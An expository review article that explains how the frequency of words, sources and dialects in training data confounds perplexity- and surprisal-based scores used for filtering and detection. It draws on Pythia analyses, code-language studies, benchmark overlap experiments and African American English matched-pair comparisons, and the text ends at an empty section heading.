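# Training data frequency as a confound in likelihood-based safety scores

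## How training frequency enters a likelihood score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given what came before. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole text, and any number computed from it is a likelihood score. Developers use these scores to filter training corpora, detect out-of-distribution inputs (inputs from a distribution other than the one a system was designed for), flag machine-written or anomalous text, and shape the rewards that train other models. In each case the score is a proxy for another property, such as quality or authorship. But the probabilities depend on how often things occurred in the model's training data, so a text can score well or badly because its words, source or dialect were common or rare there, regardless of its quality or safety.

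In African American English (AAE), "He be driving his grandmother to church" means that he drives her regularly, because "be" in this position marks a habit. A speaker of Standard American English (SAE) would write "He usually drives his grandmother to church." *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared the perplexity of tweets in AAE with that of SAE rewrites of the same tweets. Perplexity is high when a model predicts a text poorly, and the AAE version of the median pair had 2.89 times the perplexity of the SAE version. As a hypothetical example, suppose the SAE sentence about the grandmother has a perplexity of 40 and a filter rejects every text above 100. At the measured ratio, the AAE sentence would score about 116, and the filter would reject it.

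AAE is rare in training data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a dialect classifier over 12 open training corpora. It labelled 0.18% of documents as AAE in the least filtered corpus, 0.007% in another, and 0.0009% in a corpus restricted to educational text. Even these figures are probably too high. When native speakers checked a sample from one corpus, they found features of AAE in fewer than half of the documents the classifier had picked out, many of which were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The paired tweets show that the gap in perplexity exists, but Yang trained no models, so we don't know whether rarity causes it.

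### From token probabilities to error rates

Models divide text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write p(w | c) for the probability that a model gives to token w after context c. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of ln p(w | c) over its tokens. The surprisal of one token is −ln p(w | c), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural: a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, and one with probability 1/1,000 has 6.9. Mean surprisal is the average over a text of N tokens, and perplexity is its exponential:

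perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(w | c) )

*Paloma* (Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) uses this form in its benchmark of how well models fit different kinds of text. A perplexity of 40 means that the model predicted the text about as well as a random guess among 40 equally likely tokens at each step. Because perplexity is the exponential of mean surprisal, adding to mean surprisal multiplies perplexity. An extra 0.1 nats per token raises perplexity by about 11%, and Yang's factor of 2.89 corresponds to an extra 1.06 nats per token.

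Surprisal is easy to confuse with predictive entropy, and some papers use the word "entropy" for mean surprisal. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) defines both. Surprisal is calculated for the token that occurred. Predictive entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could have occurred, weighted by their probabilities, so it measures how spread out the model's prediction was before the next token appeared. A model that is very confident in the wrong token has low entropy but high surprisal.

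To turn a score into a decision, someone sets a threshold and flags every text on one side of it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless or human-written texts that are flagged, which depends on the threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, whatever the threshold, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A detector can have a high AUROC over a whole test set and still flag far too many harmless texts from one small group of writers, because that group contributes few of the positive-negative pairs AUROC is based on.

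### Why training reproduces the frequencies of the corpus

Next-token training adjusts a model to minimize the average surprisal of its training data. If a context occurs 100 times in the corpus, followed by token A 90 times and token B 10 times, a model that gives A and B equal probability has an average surprisal of 0.69 nats there. Giving A 99% and B 1% lowers this to 0.47, and the minimum, 0.33, is reached at 90% and 10%. The same holds in every context, so an ideally trained model's conditional probabilities equal the conditional frequencies of the corpus. Averaging these probabilities over all contexts gives each token's overall share of the corpus, called the token prior.

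A model trained with this objective assigns a low probability to a rare continuation, whether it is rare because it is wrong or because the corpus contains few documents by people who use it.

Real models only approximate the ideal, and the approximation changes with training. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, followed a small model through its training and found that its surprisals reflected little besides word frequency early on, but that this link weakened as training continued. Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, point out that tuning a model to follow instructions or to reason shifts its distribution away from raw corpus frequencies, which can weaken the link further.

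### The word-level route

Frequency enters the score of a single token through an identity. Multiply and divide p(w | c) by the token prior p(w), then take logarithms:

ln p(w | c) = ln p(w) + ln [ p(w | c) / p(w) ]

The last term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between token and context. It is positive when the context makes the token more likely than usual and negative when it makes the token less likely. The token's surprisal in context is therefore its surprisal based on frequency alone, −ln p(w), minus the PMI.

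Suppose two tokens fit their contexts equally well, in that each is 50 times as likely there as in the corpus overall. The first makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens in the corpus, so its probability in context is 0.05 and its surprisal is 3.0 nats. The second makes up 1 in 100,000, so its probability in context is 0.0005 and its surprisal is 7.6 nats. The difference of 4.6 nats is the logarithm of the hundredfold difference in frequency. In a 20-token sentence, replacing the first token with the second adds 0.23 nats to the mean surprisal and raises the perplexity by 26%, even though both tokens fit equally well.

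In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule to write the same split as a prior multiplied by a term for how well the token fits the preceding text. They then filter training data using the prior alone. Other methods subtract the prior to keep only the contextual part.

How much of a word's surprisal is due to frequency depends on the source of the frequency estimate. Hopton and colleagues compare "salt" and "coriander" after the prefix "The soup was seasoned with". The multilingual model mGPT gives the two words surprisals of 2.96 and 8.58 (in the paper's units). With word frequencies from a standard lexical database, their PMI values are almost equal, at 11.66 and 11.52, so nearly all of coriander's extra surprisal comes from its rarity. With frequencies estimated from text sampled from mGPT itself, coriander is much rarer, and its PMI is 22.94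 against 16.67 for salt. By this estimate, the context offsets much of coriander's greater rarity, but not all of it. Hopton and colleagues argue that surprisal and frequency should come from the same model, because the identity relating them to PMI holds exactly only within one distribution. This is right in principle but may be difficult in practice. Text sampled from mGPT leans toward Hebrew, Greek and Russian, which may be why even the English word "the" looks rare by this method.

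A rare word need not be surprising in context. If the context fully determines it, as with the last word of a famous quotation, its PMI equals its surprisal based on frequency alone, so its surprisal in context is zero. PMI cannot exceed this bound, which *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (2020) states explicitly. The same paper notes that a word may also have low surprisal simply because it is frequent across many contexts, without fitting the current one especially well. A text must contain enough rare words for its length before they move its average surprisal very far. In one test by Bhagia and colleagues, about 5% of vocabulary entries, mostly common ones, accounted for roughly half of the total surprisal.

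Every word in "He be driving" is common, so "be" has a high prior probability. But "be" seldom follows "He" in a corpus made up mostly of Standard American English (SAE), so the pair has negative pointwise mutual information (PMI), which raises the surprisal of "be". Subtracting word frequency would not remove this increase. Explaining it requires looking at whole sources of text.

### The source-level route

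Training corpora are mixtures. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) writes the probability of a text x as a weighted sum over k sources:

p(x) = h₁p₁(x) + h₂p₂(x) + … + hₖpₖ(x)

Here hᵢ is the share of source i in the mix and pᵢ(x) is the probability of the text within that source. Since no term of the sum is negative, p(x) is at least hᵢpᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives a ceiling on what rarity can cost:

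−ln p(x) ≤ −ln pᵢ(x) + ln(1/hᵢ)

A model that has learned the mixture perfectly therefore adds at most ln(1/hᵢ) to the surprisal of a text from source i, compared with a model built for that source alone. For a source that makes up 1% of the mix this is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. It is a charge on the whole text, however long the text may be. At the first token the model gives the rare source a weight of only 1% and predicts mostly as if the text came from somewhere else. Each token typical of the rare source raises that weight, and after enough of them the model is predicting almost as well as a specialist. Over 200 tokens the 4.6 nats come to 0.023 per token, which raises perplexity by about 2%. (The full amount falls due only if the text reveals its source. A passage that could just as well have come from a common source costs less.)

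An ideal model would hardly penalise rare sources, except in very short texts. But models learn rare sources badly. If a model's predictions for a source are still off by an average of 0.3 nats per token after it has identified the source, that excess recurs at every token and raises perplexity by 35% (a factor of e^0.3), however long the text is. At about 15 tokens, this recurring penalty equals the one-off penalty of 4.6 nats for the source's rarity. At 200 tokens, the recurring penalty totals 60 nats, while the one-off penalty is still 4.6.

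| Length of text | One-off cost of a 1% source (4.6 nats) | Recurring cost of 0.3 nats per token | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | perplexity up 26% | up 35% | up 70% |
| 200 tokens | up 2% | up 35% | up 38% |
| 2,000 tokens | up 0.2% | up 35% | up 35% |

An excess of 0.3 nats is a modest assumption. Yang gave nine base models reasoning questions in both dialects, and the AAE versions averaged 0.56 nats more surprisal per token. How much of that excess comes from imperfect learning is unknown, but the arithmetic of mixtures shows that the one-off penalty cannot account for much of such gaps. If AAE makes up 0.007% of the training data, the one-off penalty is 9.6 nats. The excess in Yang's median pair of tweets, 1.06 nats per token, passes that total after nine tokens. The companies behind these models do not publish their full training mixes, so the 0.007% figure comes from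 other corpora, but if AAE were ten times rarer, the penalty would grow by only 2.3 nats.

A model learns a rare source less well partly because it sees fewer examples of it. *BiMix* (2024) varied the share of single sources in a training mix while holding the number of training steps fixed, and found that the loss on a source (its mean surprisal on held-out text) follows a power law in its share. If the exponent were 0.05, for example, a tenfold cut in share would raise the loss by 12%, or 0.3 nats per token on a loss of 2.5 nats. Limited capacity may also contribute. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) models sources as sharing fundamental skills, differing in specialised ones, and competing for the model's limited capacity. Under that model, AAE would benefit from everything it shares with SAE, which is most of the language, and the loss would be concentrated in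 the constructions that set AAE apart.

Bhagia and colleagues offer the cleanest evidence that the training mix drives the recurring per-token penalty, because they held the test texts fixed and changed the corpus. They trained six models of equal size with the same vocabulary, each on a different well-known corpus. Two of the three models trained only on general web crawls reached perplexities above 10,000 on logs from Ubuntu IRC, a technical chat channel, while their perplexities on most other sources in the same collection were in the low tens. The third had a perplexity of 8,056 on scientific papers from arXiv. The three models whose corpora also included curated, non-web sources showed no such spikes. Going from a perplexity of 20 to one of 10,000 takes 6.2 extra nats per token, which a one-time penalty could not produce. These are extreme cases. The chat logs and papers are full of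 usernames, shell commands and typesetting code, and cleaning filters had probably removed most such material from the web-only corpora, so the comparison has more to do with whether a model saw such material at all than with how often it did.

A shift of 0.3 nats can triple the false positive rate for a group of writers. Suppose the mean surprisal of harmless SAE texts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and the threshold is set to flag the highest 5%. If a rare dialect adds 0.3 nats to every text, the false positive rate for its writers is 15%. A shift of 0.56 nats makes it 30%. If these writers supply 1% of the texts, the 0.3-nat shift raises the overall rate only from 5.0% to 5.1%, which nobody looking at the total would notice.

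### Other causes of the same symptom

A text from a small group or an unusual source can have high perplexity for at least four reasons other than training frequency, so high perplexity doesn't prove that frequency is the cause.

Tokenisation is the alternative explanation that researchers raise most often. A tokeniser may store "building" as one token and break "buildin'" into three, and Yang found slightly more tokens per word in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English (SAE). Splitting a word can raise or lower perplexity, because the later fragments are often easy to predict and reduce the average surprisal per token. Tokenisation also depends partly on frequency, since tokenisers derive their vocabularies from corpus counts. When Yang forced models to process both dialects character by character, the AAE texts still had higher predictive entropy, so the way the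 tokeniser splits words at the time of use does not fully explain the difference. Perplexities per token are not comparable between models with different vocabularies, so Bhagia and colleagues use bits per byte (total surprisal in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes) in such cases.

Sources also differ in how predictable they could ever be. Usernames in a chat log are close to arbitrary, so no amount of training on chat logs would make the next one easy to guess. This unpredictability is a property of pᵢ, so it would remain even if source i were the whole corpus. Bhagia and colleagues use the median perplexity across their six models as a rough guide to a source's intrinsic difficulty.

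Errors also raise perplexity. When Yang replaced 5% of the characters in the SAE tweets at random, perplexity in the median pair rose by a factor of 2.33, not far below the 2.89 for AAE. The mechanism is partly the same at the level of the single token, because a misspelling is also a rare string. But a misspelling, unlike a dialect feature, is a defect, so a quality filter might reasonably count it against a text.

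The fourth factor is complexity. Dense technical prose packs more information into each word, so its surprisal will be higher even for a model trained on plenty of text from the field. Short documents can also look complex or rare, because the opening tokens of any document have little context. Bhagia and colleagues warn about this in their results on fringe internet forums. The platform with short posts had high perplexities and the forums with long threads had lower ones, and this difference had little to do with what people posted.

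Two kinds of experiment help separate these causes. Matched pairs, which hold the content fixed and change the dialect, control for topic and largely for complexity, but they leave tokenisation, intrinsic variability and frequency mixed together. Changing the training corpus while keeping the test text the same isolates the contribution of training, but it requires training models, and few groups have done it.

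### When frequency is a confound and when it is part of the signal

Frequency always affects the score. It is a confound when it is also associated with the property the score is supposed to measure, or with a group of writers, so that someone reading the score mistakes the effect of frequency for the effect of the property. Momen and Zarrieß used surprisal to pick out the 353 novel metaphors among 15,155 metaphorical words, on the theory that context does not predict a novel metaphor. The smallest of their models reached an AUROC of 0.83 at the end of its training, but word frequency alone, with no context, reached 0.90. Novel metaphors tend to use rare words, and surprisal may have picked them out largely because those words were rare.

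Rarity is useful to measure for other purposes. High perplexity on a community's writing is a fair warning that a model may serve that community poorly. Bhagia and colleagues similarly say that a better fit to a dialect suggests a better chatbot for the people who speak it. Seo and colleagues defend frequency as a criterion for choosing training data on related grounds. They mixed Chinese documents into an English corpus. When the Chinese text amounted to 1% of the English, their frequency-based filter classed nearly all of it as noise, and once it passed 20% the filter began to treat it as ordinary language. They argue that a model cannot learn Chinese from so little text, so at 1% the text is useless for training. That may well hold for a separate language and a small corpus. It is less convincing for a dialect, which shares most of its grammar and vocabulary with the rest of the data.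 Removing rare text also makes it rarer in the data for the next model.

Whether training frequency is a confound depends on how the score is used. A detector meant to flag text unlike its training data works correctly when it flags "He be driving his grandmother to church," if such sentences are rare in that data. Frequency becomes a confound when an operator takes the flag to mean that the message is an attack. One attempt to remove the effect of rarity is the likelihood ratio, which divides a text's probability under one model by its probability under a background model.

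Whose text is wrongly flagged depends on whether a detector looks for high or low perplexity. Quality filters and anomaly detectors mostly flag high perplexity, so their false positives are harmless texts from rare sources. Detectors of machine-written text tend to flag low perplexity, because generated text is usually predictable to a language model, and this puts people who write in common words and stock phrases at risk. The standard filtering procedure that Seo and colleagues describe excludes both extremes. A small reference model scores every document in a corpus, and the filter removes those whose perplexity is farthest from the median in either direction. A text in African American English (AAE) may therefore pass a machine-text detector but be removed by a corpus filter.

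## How closely scores follow counts in the training data

The token prior forms part of every surprisal. To measure how large that part is in a real model, researchers need public training data, so that they can count how often each word occurred and compare the counts with the surprisals. Pythia, a family of open models, allows this. Its developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order and released checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at many points during training.

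### Word counts and surprisal in Pythia

Momen and Zarrieß used eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, to measure the surprisal of 15,155 metaphorical words, each in its sentence. Crowd workers had already rated the novelty of each metaphor on a scale from −1 to 1. Momen and Zarrieß estimated each word's frequency both from a lexical database that pools many kinds of English text and by counting the word in Pythia's training data.

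Word frequency predicted the novelty ratings better than surprisal did at every model size. Rarer words were rated as more novel, with a rank correlation of 0.66 using the database and 0.63 using the training counts. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation for surprisal was 0.45 with the smallest model and 0.31 with the largest.

| Score | Rank correlation with rarity in training data | Rank correlation with rated novelty | AUROC for novel metaphors |
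|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, 70M parameters | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Surprisal, 410M | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Surprisal, 1.4B | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Surprisal, 12B | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Rarity in training data alone | 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The ranking of training counts accounts for 37% of the variation in the smallest model's surprisal ranking and 19% in the largest model's, as measured by the square of the correlation between the two rankings.

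For the 70M model, Momen and Zarrieß repeated the comparison at 154 checkpoints. The correlation between surprisal and training counts was 0.39 after 32 training steps, 0.68 at step 64 and 0.95 at step 128, when the model had processed 268 million tokens and its predictions reflected little more than word counts. The correlation then fell to 0.71 by step 1,000 and settled near 0.60. Surprisal's agreement with the novelty ratings rose and fell with it, also peaking at step 128, at 0.62. Momen and Zarrieß did not test intermediate checkpoints of the larger models, so it is unknown whether those follow the same curve on this task.

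### Why the link weakens as models grow

Studies of reading first drew attention to the effect of model size. Psycholinguists record how long people look at each word and test whether surprisal predicts that time. Up to a point, better models predict reading times better, as researchers expected, but among modern models the larger ones predict them worse. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) traces this to rare words.

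Oh and colleagues compared four model families on four collections of reading times and sorted the words into fifths by frequency. Large models' disadvantage in predicting reading times was greatest for the rarest fifth. They gave these words much lower surprisals than small models did, and so underestimated how long people spent on them. In the Pythia checkpoints, size made little difference up to step 1,000, but from step 2,000 the larger models kept improving at predicting rare words while the smaller ones slowed down. When Oh and colleagues removed all but the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context, the surprisal of rare words rose in every model, and it rose more in the larger ones. Part of the larger models' advantage in predicting rare words therefore comes from using text further back.

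This would explain the declining correlations in the table. If a large model can infer from the previous paragraph that "coriander" is likely, the word's rarity adds little to its surprisal.

Word sequences can be counted as well as single words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tests how well three predictors explain the log-probabilities that 1,418 checkpoints gave to words in ordinary sentences. The predictors are the word's frequency, its similarity in meaning to the context, and its 5-gram probability, which is how often the word followed the same four words in a corpus (or fewer words, where that sequence never occurred). Early in training, when word frequency had its strongest influence, the three predictors together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model.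 They still explained at least half at the end. As training went on, word frequency became less influential and 5-gram probability more so, and this shift was greater in larger models. Even after this shift, the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts warranted.

So a large model's score follows counts of single words less closely and counts of word sequences more closely, and both kinds of count come from the training data. The weaker link to word counts does not imply a smaller penalty for "He be driving", because its words are common and only their sequence is rare. Neither team tested this.

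These comparisons are correlations, so they cannot show that a model's own training data is responsible. Michaelov and colleagues repeated their analysis with counts from a corpus the model had not trained on, and the results barely changed, presumably because large English corpora have similar word frequencies. In the metaphor study, counts from Pythia's own data correlated with surprisal slightly better than those from the general database, but only by about 0.04.

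### Choosing a small model as the scorer

Developers who filter a large corpus often score it with a small model, because the computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The 12B Pythia model needs about 170 times as much computation per token as the 70M one. But in the figures above, word frequency accounts for about twice as much of the variation in the smaller model's surprisals as in the larger model's.

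Training the small model for longer would hardly help. Its correlation with word counts was already down to 0.63 after 4 billion tokens, and the remaining 296 billion lowered it only to 0.61. Model size makes more difference. Going from 70 million to 410 million parameters lowers the correlation by 0.10, and going from there to 12 billion lowers it by another 0.07, so a developer worried about word frequency would gain most by avoiding the smallest models. Changing the architecture probably would not help. When Michaelov and colleagues trained three architectures on identical data, the log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onward, though the models were small and the training runs short. These results all concern the surprisal of individual words, and nobody in these studies checked how much of the difference remains after averaging over a whole document.

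Testing candidate scorers on labelled examples can lead a developer to choose the wrong one. In the metaphor task, the two smallest models are practically level with the highest AUROCs of the eight, at 0.83, and the 70M model's checkpoint at step 128 reaches 0.90. A developer who picked the best performer would choose an almost untrained model whose surprisals reflect little more than word counts. The same would happen in any task where the labels correlate with word rarity.

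Human judgements do not necessarily protect against this, because people also respond to word frequency. The crowd workers rated "prying" as a novel metaphor in a sentence about the prying eyes of U-boat captains. "Prying eyes" is a stock phrase, so they may have been reacting to how uncommon the word is. In a study of reading in eleven languages, Hopton and colleagues also confirmed that word frequency can predict reading time better than surprisal in context does, even when both come from the same model.

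Michaelov and Levy (2026) found in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that models fit reading times best when their surprisals most resemble counts of single words, pairs and triples. Across the Pythia checkpoints, the closer a model's surprisals came to word-pair counts, the better they predicted the time readers first spent on a word, with a correlation of 0.97 in one dataset and 0.99 in another. They explain this differently from Oh and colleagues, arguing that the eyes move on before the reader has fully processed the preceding context, so reading time mostly reflects short sequences. On either explanation, a scorer may predict human reading times well because its scores closely follow frequency counts.

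### Programming languages and their share of the training data

Programming languages differ widely in their shares of the training data, so they can be used to test whether scores follow counts at the level of whole sources. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, measured the perplexity of 2,254 files in 14 languages with 18 models. They chose projects under licences that Meta had excluded from the training data of LLaMA, its family of open models, so the files should have been new to the original LLaMA. They compared each language's perplexity with its share of the GitHub projects in that training data.

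The result does not support the frequency explanation. The correlation between share and perplexity was −0.14 (p = 0.62), or −0.44 by rank (p = 0.12). Larger shares went with lower perplexity, as expected, but neither correlation was statistically significant. JavaScript had the largest share but only middling perplexity.

This is a weak null result. With 14 languages, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.54 in magnitude to reach significance, and an approximate 95% interval around −0.44 runs from −0.8 to 0.1, which is compatible with a strong relationship or with none. Kotti and colleagues also measured share by number of projects, which may be a poor guide to the number of tokens. They cite an earlier evaluation that is more consistent with the frequency explanation, in which code-completion models did better in Python and Java than in the less popular Rust and Scala.

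Perplexity correlated more strongly with other traits of the languages. Languages the study classed as strongly typed, such as Java and C#, had lower perplexity than scripting languages (p ≈ 0.013), and newer languages had lower perplexity than older ones (rank correlation of −0.72). Shell, the language of the command line, had the highest perplexity in all 18 models. Kotti and colleagues suggest that declared types limit what can come next, which would make a language easier to predict regardless of how much of it the training data contained. These findings are also correlations, and the researchers say that establishing a cause would require controlled corpora or similar experiments.

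The null result also doesn't contradict *BiMix*, whose experiments varied the share of one source at a time. Comparing Java with Shell mixes any effect of share with large differences in how inherently predictable the two languages are. The relative perplexities of two sources are therefore poor evidence about their shares, and vice versa.

### Word overlap between training corpora and benchmarks

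The best evidence of cause comes from a study that trained models on different data. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, asked how far benchmark accuracy depends on whether a benchmark's words were common in training. Many multiple-choice benchmarks use likelihood directly: the evaluator computes the probability of each answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Kim and colleagues measured overlap with a quantity called unigram cross-entropy:

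UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is word w's share of the benchmark and P(w) is its share of the training corpus. UCE is the average surprisal of the benchmark's words, calculated only from their frequencies in the corpus. If UCE is one bit lower, the benchmark's words are twice as common in the corpus, on geometric average.

Kim and colleagues first trained models of three sizes from scratch on four well-known corpora, using the same recipe within each size. Models trained on corpora with lower UCE were more accurate on all ten benchmarks. Nearly every benchmark word occurred in every corpus, so the difference was in how common the words were. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this result is only an association, because the corpora also differ in genre and cleaning methods.

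They then changed the overlap within a single corpus. They ranked its documents by their effect on UCE for seven target benchmarks, kept the best 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each subset. With DCLM, a large web corpus, accuracy on the targets rose at each step as UCE fell, by about 14 percentage points per bit. The correlation was −0.997, but from only five levels of filtering. With FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, accuracy rose by about 8 points per bit. The strictest filter there lowered UCE by 0.39 bits, which makes the target words about 30% more common on average, and raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.9%.

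Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend, which counts against the idea that the filter simply kept better documents. Leaked test questions explain little of the gain. When Kim and colleagues removed the DCLM documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, then repeated the selection and training, 3.4 of the original 4.1 points remained.

This shows that choosing training data for word overlap raises scores. The cause may not be word frequency itself, because documents that share a benchmark's words also tend to share its topics, facts and phrasing. The scores also measure accuracy, which depends on how the answers to one question compare with each other, so the result is weak evidence of the size of any shift in perplexity. UCE failed to order the corpora on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. The grammar test compares pairs of almost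 identical sentences, so most of the word frequencies cancel out. None of the benchmarks measured safety, but a safety benchmark that compares the likelihoods of fixed answers could be affected in the same way.

### When perplexity tracks a real property

Perplexity can also predict things that seem to have little to do with word counts. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, computed the perplexity of more than two million paper abstracts, all published after the models' training data ended. They asked 11 scientists to name surprising and unsurprising papers. With Llama-3-8B, the surprising papers had an average perplexity of 13.2 and the unsurprising ones less than 10. Retracted papers scored 12.0, compared with 9.2 for the whole collection. In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers were more likely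 to appear in both the most and the least prestigious journals. In the arts and humanities, they were less likely to appear in the most prestigious journals.

Testing only on later papers rules out memorisation, but it does nothing about frequency, since a new abstract can still consist of common or rare words. Zhang and Evans controlled the journal results for abstract length, month of publication and research field. Comparing papers within a field removes some differences between sources, but none of these controls holds word frequency constant. Their lists of distinguishing words suggest that it matters. "Extraordinary", "unconventional" and "unprecedented" were typical of high-perplexity papers, while "old", "usual" and "related" were typical of low-perplexity ones. (Other words on the high-perplexity list, such as "create" and "discover", are common, so frequency is probably not the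 whole explanation.)

One check on wording replaced up to ten words with synonyms in each of 1,000 abstracts, and perplexity moved by less than half a standard deviation. The paper concludes that perplexity reflects scientific meaning and not simply phrasing. But ten words are only about 5% of a typical abstract, and half a standard deviation is a loose limit for so small a change. A more direct check would add the average word frequency of each abstract to the regressions, as reading researchers routinely do. The association with surprise stands, but until someone does this, no one knows how much of it comes from rare vocabulary. Some overlap would be legitimate, since new ideas often need unusual words. The associations are also weak for individual papers, with a correlation between perplexity and average reviewer rating as low as 0.03 in some models.

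Brain recordings provide a stronger counterexample. The N400 is an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a person sees a word, and researchers link it to how the brain activates the word's meaning. Michaelov and Levy cite studies in which more powerful models with more training data predicted the N400 better. These models' surprisals follow word counts least, so their advantage is unlikely to come from word frequency. However, *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models are worse at predicting fMRI data, which measures brain activity through blood flow, as they are at predicting reading times.

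## What changes when only the dialect changes

Comparisons between whole corpora or programming languages mix frequency with many other differences. Pairs of texts matched to differ only in dialect remove most of those other differences. How well this works depends on who or what wrote the second text in each pair.

### How researchers make the pairs

The tweets in Yang's comparison come from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, by Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020). They took 2,019 tweets that a classifier had marked as AAE with at least 99.9% confidence, and paid crowd workers to rewrite them in SAE. The original tweets are natural writing, although such a strict threshold favours those with the most distinctive features. The rewrites are less natural, because workers had instructions to expand acronyms and insert standard grammar, and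 they may also be more formal and more conventionally spelled. Some of the perplexity gap may therefore be the difference between casual and careful writing, which would also appear if someone tidied up an SAE speaker's tweets. Rewriting can also change the meaning. Native AAE speakers judged 90% of the 156 pairs they checked to be equivalent in intent.

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions from published reasoning tests from SAE into AAE, and had other speakers check that the results sounded natural. The original SAE questions may have been in a model's training data, which would lower their perplexity and exaggerate the perplexity gap between the dialects.

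*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) converts text into a dialect using rules for 189 grammatical features that linguists have recorded across 50 dialects of English. It applies a feature wherever it can if the dialect requires it, 60% of the time if the feature is moderately common, and 30% of the time if it is rare. The rules change only grammar, which makes the comparison clean, but they leave out vocabulary and can insert more dialect features than people use. Faulty conversions may also raise perplexity for reasons unrelated to dialect. Each of the 92 rules that speakers tested was right more than 81% of the time, but errors add up within a sentence. Accuracy for whole questions was 82.7% in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English.

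Some newer collections use a language model as the translator. *EnDive* (2025) did so because the rules' success rate varied between datasets and dialects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) has the largest set of real AAE tweets with SAE counterparts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the SAE side of its 17,479 pairs. Generated text is usually predictable to other language models, so these pairs probably overstate the likelihood gap between the dialects.

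### Meaning and token counts

Yang used both the tweets and the rule-based pairs, and first checked that the two sides of each pair had similar meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 when they point in the same direction. The tweet pairs averaged 0.92 and the rule-based pairs more than 0.98, against 0.41 for unrelated documents. These scores rule out gross mismatches in meaning but not subtle ones. Rule-based pairs share most of their words, so they would score high even if the embedding model did not distinguish habitual "be" from plain "is". Tweets with 5% of their characters replaced at random scored 0.956, higher than the tweet pairs. The speakers' judgements are better evidence that the two sides mean the same thing.

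The AAE tweets had about 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE rewrites, averaged over seven tokenisers, or about one and a half extra tokens in a 21-word tweet. In the rule-based pairs, AAE, Appalachian and Chicano English also took more tokens than SAE, but Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. The order of the five dialects was the same for every tokeniser.

### How far perplexity rises

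An appendix to Yang's paper gives the perplexity of each altered text divided by that of its SAE counterpart. The figures below are medians across models.

| Version compared with SAE | Rule-based pairs | Tweets | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean English | 4.92 | – | – |
| Indian English | 3.99 | – | – |
| AAE | 3.13 | 2.89 | 1.65 |
| Appalachian English | 2.10 | – | – |
| Chicano English | 1.46 | – | – |
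| SAE, 5% of characters replaced | 3.08 | 2.33 | 1.36 |
| SAE, 15% of characters deleted | 12.53 | 9.64 | 2.06 |
| SAE in alternating capitals | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| French translation | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Khmer translation | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

The AAE version had the higher perplexity in 92% of the tweet pairs and 96% of the reasoning questions. The ratio between the two versions' perplexities is smaller for the questions, perhaps because much of their content, such as numbers and names, is the same in both dialects. Lin and colleagues measured somewhat larger ratios on their version of the same questions. Average perplexity rose from 9.4 to 17.5 in Llama-3.1-70B and slightly more than doubled in two Phi-3 models.

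Singaporean and Indian English have the highest ratios of the five dialects but use the fewest tokens, so extra tokens cannot explain high ratios in general. Their low token counts may contribute to the high ratios. Rules for Singaporean English often delete prepositions, which are usually easy to predict, and removing easy tokens raises the average surprisal per token.

Frequency isn't needed to explain the ranking of the dialects either, since the ratios may reflect how much of each sentence the rules changed. Singaporean English has many obligatory features that SAE lacks, while Ziems and colleagues found that few of the pervasive features of Chicano English differ from SAE.

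The Khmer result contradicts a simple frequency account. Khmer is far rarer than English in training data, yet the Khmer translations of the tweets had a twentieth of the perplexity. The likely reason is that tokenisers break Khmer script into many short, easily predicted fragments. Alternating capitals probably lower perplexity in the same way. Per-token ratios are therefore a poor guide to rarity when tokenisers split two texts very differently. This matters much less for AAE, which has only slightly more tokens than SAE, and the extra tokens would tend to lower its perplexity.

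### What remains without subword tokens

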